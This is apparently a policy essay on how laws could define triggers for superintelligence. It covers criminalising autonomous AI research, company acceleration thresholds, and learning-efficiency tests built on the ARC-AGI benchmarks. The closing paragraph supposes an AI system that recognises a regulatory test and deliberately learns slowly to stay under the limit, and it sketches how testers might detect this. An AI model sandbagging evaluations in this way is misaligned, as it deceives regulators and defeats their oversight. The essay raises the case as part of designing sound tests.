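Section 6 of ControlAI's draft lists automated AI research as an "ASI precursor accelerant", meaning a scientific or technological goal that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The research activities covered include choosing hypotheses, designing experiments, training and testing models, generating data, changing reward mechanisms, running whole research projects and designing AI chips. The draft would make it a crime to work deliberately towards having AI do a substantial part of this research with "material autonomy", with the same maximum penalties as for developing superintelligence.

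A system acts with *material autonomy* if it determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved these before each material stage. The definition does not depend on how good the system is or how much it speeds up research. The table applies this definition to four kinds of work.

| Work | Does the AI influence the methods? | Does a person approve each stage first? | Does section 6 apply? |
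|---|---|---|---|
| A coding assistant carries out a researcher's plan | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| A program searches overnight for better training settings | Yes | Only the range of settings | Unclear |
| Claude agents run the experiment on supervising stronger models | Yes | No | Probably |
| Agents propose experiments, and a person approves them all unread | Yes | Formally | Perhaps not |

The overnight search shows most clearly how the section could cover ordinary software. Engineers have used such programs for years, and the draft's broad definition of an AI system could include these programs. A court might exclude them by deciding that a researcher who sets the range has specified the method, or that the program does too little of the research to count as "substantial". Software that lays out AI chips raises the same problem.

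The Claude experiment is a harder case because its purpose was safety. The agents chose the training methods and designed the experiments, so the work is on the list. Section 14, which creates the offence, has no exception for research into controlling AI. A legislator who wants that research to continue could license it, although the same agents could also look for ways to make models more capable.

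The fourth case exposes a loophole in section 6. The draft's section on dangerous skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but section 6 lacks that wording. A company could argue that a manager who clicks "approve" a hundred times a day has approved every stage. The sponsors could close the loophole by repeating the phrase there and requiring the person to understand the proposal. That would also limit research to the speed at which people can read.

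### The MIRI treaty, company thresholds and a waiting period

Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose an agreement that is simpler in one respect, because its restrictions would be the same whether people or machines did the research. It would restrict research on AI algorithms that advances towards superintelligence, and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers. The aim is to stop before anyone creates a human-level AI system that could automate AI research, because the resulting feedback loop might produce vastly superhuman AI within months or a few years.

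The limits on training computation that accompany these restrictions could not stop the loop on their own, because people could still use existing models to look for better algorithms. A better algorithm could make every permitted training run more productive. Inspectors would also find it much harder to detect a conversation about algorithms than a building full of chips.

According to Cotra, the version of Anthropic's voluntary safety framework in force since July 2026 sets a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic reaches this threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* used a higher figure. Its top level for self-improvement required either a superhuman research agent or a generation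 of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

These thresholds measure what legislators care about more directly than a count of task families does, but they leave the measurement to the company. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, unlike the public statement, put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company had exceeded two. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

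In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic chief executive Amodei instead proposed a legal rule requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. He would combine this with outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

The wait would matter little while each generation takes a year, but much more if the loop sped up. Even if all other work took no time, a company that had to wait 60 to 90 days each round could complete only four to six rounds a year. A company could avoid the rule by releasing many small improvements, none of them "much stronger" than the last. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a waiting period. Older models could also keep doing research during the wait, so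 the rule would slow the loop without stopping it.

### Computing limits and longer forecasts

The most serious technical objection to an AI-research trigger is that research may run short of computing power. An AI can suggest experiments very quickly, but running them takes chips. Davidson thinks the acceleration so far rules out the strongest version of this objection, since the pace of progress has roughly doubled without an obvious shortage. A shortage could still appear later. The value of some algorithms may also be apparent only in very large training runs, which would tie progress to the construction of data centres.

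METR found no bottleneck, which is evidence against an early slowdown, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic lists chips, electricity and the connections between computers as possible limits, and says that human review could become another if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. It considers a general stall unlikely. That judgment draws on Anthropic's data, but may also reflect its interest in persuading investors that progress will continue.

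In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released in November 2026, the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Anthropic's research is plausibly near full automation by the end of 2027.

A 2040 median would weaken the case for an emergency ban, but it is not a good reason to go without a trigger. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and governments prepare for much less likely disasters. If Erdil's median is right, a trigger based on measured acceleration would mostly go unused for years, whereas section 6 would prohibit much research in that time.

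### Whether research has already passed the triggers

Some of the proposed triggers describe work that AI companies already do. The table shows the most likely status of each trigger at the start of December 2026, assuming the relevant law or agreement applied to the leading laboratories.

| Trigger | Probable position |
|---|---|
| Section 6 of the British draft | Some existing projects fall within it, including the Claude experiment |
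| Sanders–Casar bill: capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Anthropic's models probably qualify if doubling the pace counts as "greatly" |
| Research limits proposed by Scher and colleagues | Much of the leading laboratories' main work would have to stop |
| Anthropic's framework: twice the earlier pace | At or very near the threshold |
| OpenAI's April 2025 framework, top level: five times the 2024 pace | Nothing in the public evidence shows it |
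| Amodei's waiting period | It would start with the next much stronger model |

Anthropic may already have met its own threshold. In a filing for its sale of shares, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra, who has not seen the unredacted version of METR's study, believes it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Whether they had could depend on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with a period that ended in October 2025, when AI was already helping with some research, but the framework's baseline is the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much.

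The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so no court could be sure that progress had doubled. The figure therefore seems unsuitable as the threshold for a crime, though it would be enough to justify an inspection or a temporary order.

METR also judged that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, so AI research could cross an early threshold before the models become dangerous. A law could therefore set stages. It could require a company to give inspectors its unredacted data at a 1.5-fold speed-up, start Amodei's waiting period at a doubling, and stop AI systems from working on their successors without government approval at a larger speed-up. The numbers would be partly arbitrary, but inspectors would at least start work while people still did enough of the research to be able to stop it.

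## Tests of how efficiently AI systems learn

AI research might remove a system's weaknesses in its next version, but a system that learns quickly could remove them itself while in use. Legislators could therefore limit how fast a system acquires new skills, regardless of which skills it already has.

A breadth test gives a weakness the same weight whether a system could overcome it in an afternoon or never. Suppose one system outperforms people in seven of ten task families and can learn each of the other three in two weeks, while another outperforms people in nine but can't learn. The second looks broader on the day of the test, but six weeks later the first outperforms people in all ten.

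### Chollet's definition

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a stated range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it had of the tasks, and how far the tasks went beyond that experience. If two systems start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a new card game, one after ten games and the other after 10,000, the first is more intelligent by this measure. Chollet counts knowledge and experience because a developer who can supply unlimited amounts of either can make a system skilled at any given task, even if it learns inefficiently.

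The definition also gives a formula for the difficulty of a task:

difficulty = H(solution | practice rule) ÷ H(solution)

H(solution) is the length of the shortest program that performs well enough in the final test. The practice rule is the shortest program that fits all the practice examples, and the numerator is the length of the shortest program that can turn the practice rule into a solution. If the practice rule already performs well enough in the test, the difficulty is zero.

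For example, a learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule is that numbers above zero are true, but the next number, −0.1, is also true, so the rule fails. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearest one labels −0.1 correctly, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75. A regulator could only estimate this kind of difficulty, since H, like K in the Legg–Hutter score, cannot be calculated in general.

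Chollet accepts that other definitions of intelligence may be valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Legislators don't have to settle this dispute, because a learning threshold is useful if fast learners soon lose their weaknesses and regulators can measure how fast a system learns.

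A test of learning efficiency would still need a task list. Chollet considers the choice of tasks subjective and recommends using ones that matter to people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. If a statute used that wording, a developer could escape it by finding one skill that its system learned less efficiently than a human does, which is the same problem that the word "all" causes in a definition based on cognitive tasks.

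### What the ARC tests ask

The ARC Prize Foundation runs a series of tests based on Chollet's definition. In ARC-AGI-1 (2019), the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says that people need about 30 seconds per puzzle. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles combine several steps of reasoning and take people about five minutes.

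ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of simple video games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and has to discover the rules and the aim without being told. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

To score each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful person takes to finish it by the number the AI takes, then squares the result. If the person needs 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit an AI gets for using fewer actions than the person.

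| Test | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | About 20% (2020 contest winner) | 53.5% (2024 contest) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24% (2025 contest winner) | 91.25% (2026 contest winner) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% or less (four leading models, March 2026) | 70.3% on the standard setup, 100% on an adapted one (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |

In the latest figures, from Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on the adapted setup in September, less than six months after the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5%. Faisal also reports that the foundation plans a fourth test, aimed at invention, for early 2027. A statute that named a particular test could be out of date before it took effect.

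A system can score higher without learning faster. A developer can have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train it on the solutions. The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two tests, whether or not developers intended it. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, for instance, used the correct code for matching numbers to colours in ARC puzzles, although its instructions had not mentioned that code. Under Chollet's definition, such practice counts as experience and should lower a system's rating, but the tests measure only what happens after they begin.

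The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are meant to differ from the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation harder. They are also better evidence about learning because the player has to gather the information. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, on the adapted setup, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even after it could finish the games.

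Astra was efficient only in its use of actions. The test does not measure how much a model thinks between moves. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, about $342 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Under a law that compared learning by cost, people would have been far ahead.

### One model with two scores

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one, mostly because the adapted setup retains more information. On the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes during a game. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and summarises the record when it grows too long.

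In July, OpenAI explained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the benchmark's official software threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest messages once the record reached 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

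That is a good reason for researchers to publish the standard score. But a regulator needs to know what customers can do with the system, and OpenAI uses both settings in its own products. If the law relied on the standard setup, regulators would be testing a model with a handicap that few users would accept. A developer could also sell a model with its memory switched off, knowing that customers would switch it back on.

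But the regulator shouldn't allow every kind of outside software. Researchers at Duke University wrote a program that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model still scored 0% on another. The ARC Prize Foundation concluded that a handcrafted strategy may not help much on games its designers haven't seen. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI models, reports that its product raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. If the games were public, that result would mean little, because the foundation has released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

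A workable rule would allow only tools finished before the experts wrote the new tasks. That would include a general memory feature and exclude a strategy written by someone who had already seen the games.

### Would a human-level threshold ban models now on sale?

The answer depends on the setup and on what "human-level" means. The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean a typical person can solve them all. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it for inclusion if at least two finished every level. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

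The table compares three possible thresholds with the scores of four models: GPT-6 Astra (62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted), GPT-6.2 Astra (70.3% standard, 100% adapted), Google's Gemini 4 Argon (49.8% standard, 97.5% adapted) and Claude Fable 5.2 (81.2% standard, no adapted score listed).

| Threshold | Models covered on the standard setup | Models covered on the adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| 48%, the average tester on public games | All four | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon |
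| 95% | None | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon |
| 100% | None | GPT-6.2 Astra |

The private games are harder for people too, so the average tester would probably score below 48% on them. A threshold at that lower level would still cover all four models.

A human-level threshold on the adapted setup would therefore have banned at least one model that people can already buy. OpenAI announced that model's release to subscribers in *GPT-6 Astra* and its successor's in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Sanders and Casar describe superintelligence as something beyond human control or smarter than any human, and a good score at unfamiliar grid games is poor evidence of either. Some supporters of a ban might still welcome a threshold that covers such models.

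ARC Prize doesn't call Astra an AGI. It points out that the games are small and predictable, have fixed goals, and lack the complexity of the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was impressed by the result but expected the model to have many problems with open-ended tasks. Astra learned new games with fewer actions than people needed, but it was far behind them at quick visual judgments.

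So a fast learner's weaknesses are not always temporary. One possible reason is that games show when a level is complete, whereas many ordinary tasks give little feedback. The ARC-AGI-3 paper argued in the spring that reasoning models do well where they have enough knowledge of a field and can get exact feedback on their answers. Astra's later success with unfamiliar games weakens the claim about knowledge but not the one about feedback. Another possible reason is that the model learns well within one game but retains nothing afterward.

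### Learning that has to last

The ARC tests barely measure *continual learning*, which means acquiring new skills over time without losing old ones. People who finished a game usually did so in about eight minutes, and the foundation stopped every attempt after 30 minutes, whereas an event planner may need months to learn which suppliers are reliable. Chollet's formal model also has the learner start afresh on every task, though he says researchers could extend it to lifelong learning.

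Physical work is also harder to learn from than the games, where nothing changes until the player moves, the same move always has the same effect, and the player can often undo a mistake. A chemist who breaks a part has to build another, and may not know whether the design, the material or bad luck caused the break. An AI that learns from 50 moves in a game might learn very little from three expensive failures in a laboratory.

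Today's models make up for poor long-term memory partly by consulting records, and GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement shows how much this can help within a game. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won this year's ARC Prize for best paper with a method that lets a model search its complete history with code.

Astra has gone further by storing what it learned as code. In one maze game, where it could run its own code, it wrote one program to find its way, another for combat and a third to predict the movements of patrols. Such programs last, and a developer could give them to every copy of the model at once. But the programs were specific to each game, so they don't show that Astra can apply a skill to a different kind of work. Some knowledge, such as how to calm an anxious client, is also hard to write as code.

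A regulator could test retention by teaching a system a new skill, giving it other work for 30 days and then testing it again. The testers should let it use its records and should repeat some earlier tests to see whether learning the new skill had damaged old ones.

### A draft learning threshold

Chollet suggested that AI developers aim for a defined threshold of intelligence within a chosen range of tasks, but as a research goal and not as a legal limit. Of the proposals described earlier, S. 2938 comes closest to a learning threshold, because it lists learning among the domains that count towards superintelligence. It doesn't say how fast a system must learn. The British draft and MIRI's proposed agreement rely on other triggers. A simple learning threshold might read:

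A system exceeds the limit if, with the same amount of practice, it improves at new tasks at least as much as people who are trained in the field but do not know the tasks. Experts must write the tasks after the system's training ends.

The invented scores below are averages over the ten task families. A score of 1.0 is the level that trained people reach after 100 practice attempts with feedback at each task.

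| Test-taker | First attempt | After 100 attempts | Improvement | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | |
| Slow learner with vast knowledge | 1.30 | 1.35 | 0.05 | No |
| Fast learner with little knowledge | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Ten-family system | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.30 | No |

The ten-family system improves 60% as much as people do, in line with its score of 0.6 for learning on the job. The results are nearly the opposite of what a legislator would want, because the law bans the only system that is still worse than people after practice and permits one that beats them on its first attempt.

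Small programs already show that efficient learning can be harmless. ARC Prize reports that CompressARC solved about 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without earlier training or outside data. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Its designers built in some basic knowledge about objects and shapes, but it has almost no other knowledge.

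Learning speed would be more useful for deciding how to count a weakness within a breadth test:

A system that trails people in a task family counts as ahead if it does better than trained people at new tasks after both have had the same practice, and still does better 30 days later.

The next table applies this version with two budgets. The people get the larger budget too.

| System | Families led now | With 100 attempts per task | With 1,000 attempts per task |
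|---|---|---|---|
| Slow learner with vast knowledge | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Fast learner with little knowledge | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Ten-family system | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

If the ban starts at 90%, it covers the knowledgeable system immediately and the fast learner only under the larger budget. It doesn't cover the ten-family system, which overtakes people at visual puzzles but not at running an event or learning on the job. Leaving that system out seems right for a law about breadth but would be a poor result for a law about catastrophe, because the system already has the abilities needed for the quick attack on a power grid.

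The budget would have to vary between families, because a system can attempt 1,000 puzzles in an afternoon but could not feasibly organise 1,000 real conferences for a test. For slow work, testers could allow as many attempts as a person normally gets in the first year of a job, and simulate some of them.

Tests that give an AI and a person equal practice can also make the AI look slower to learn than it would be in use. Suppose a system needs 100 times as many attempts as a person to learn a skill. If 100 copies practise at the same time and can combine what they learn, they could master it in about the same number of days as the person. A law meant to account for how soon a weakness will disappear should limit practice in days as well as attempts, at least for skills that copies can practise cheaply.

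A developer could try to avoid the threshold by switching off its system's memory feature, but someone could switch it back on at almost no cost, so the cost-of-removal rule would disregard the change. A system that recognised the test and deliberately learned slowly would be harder to deal with. Testers could check its performance in ordinary use and look for sudden improvement after the official test ended.
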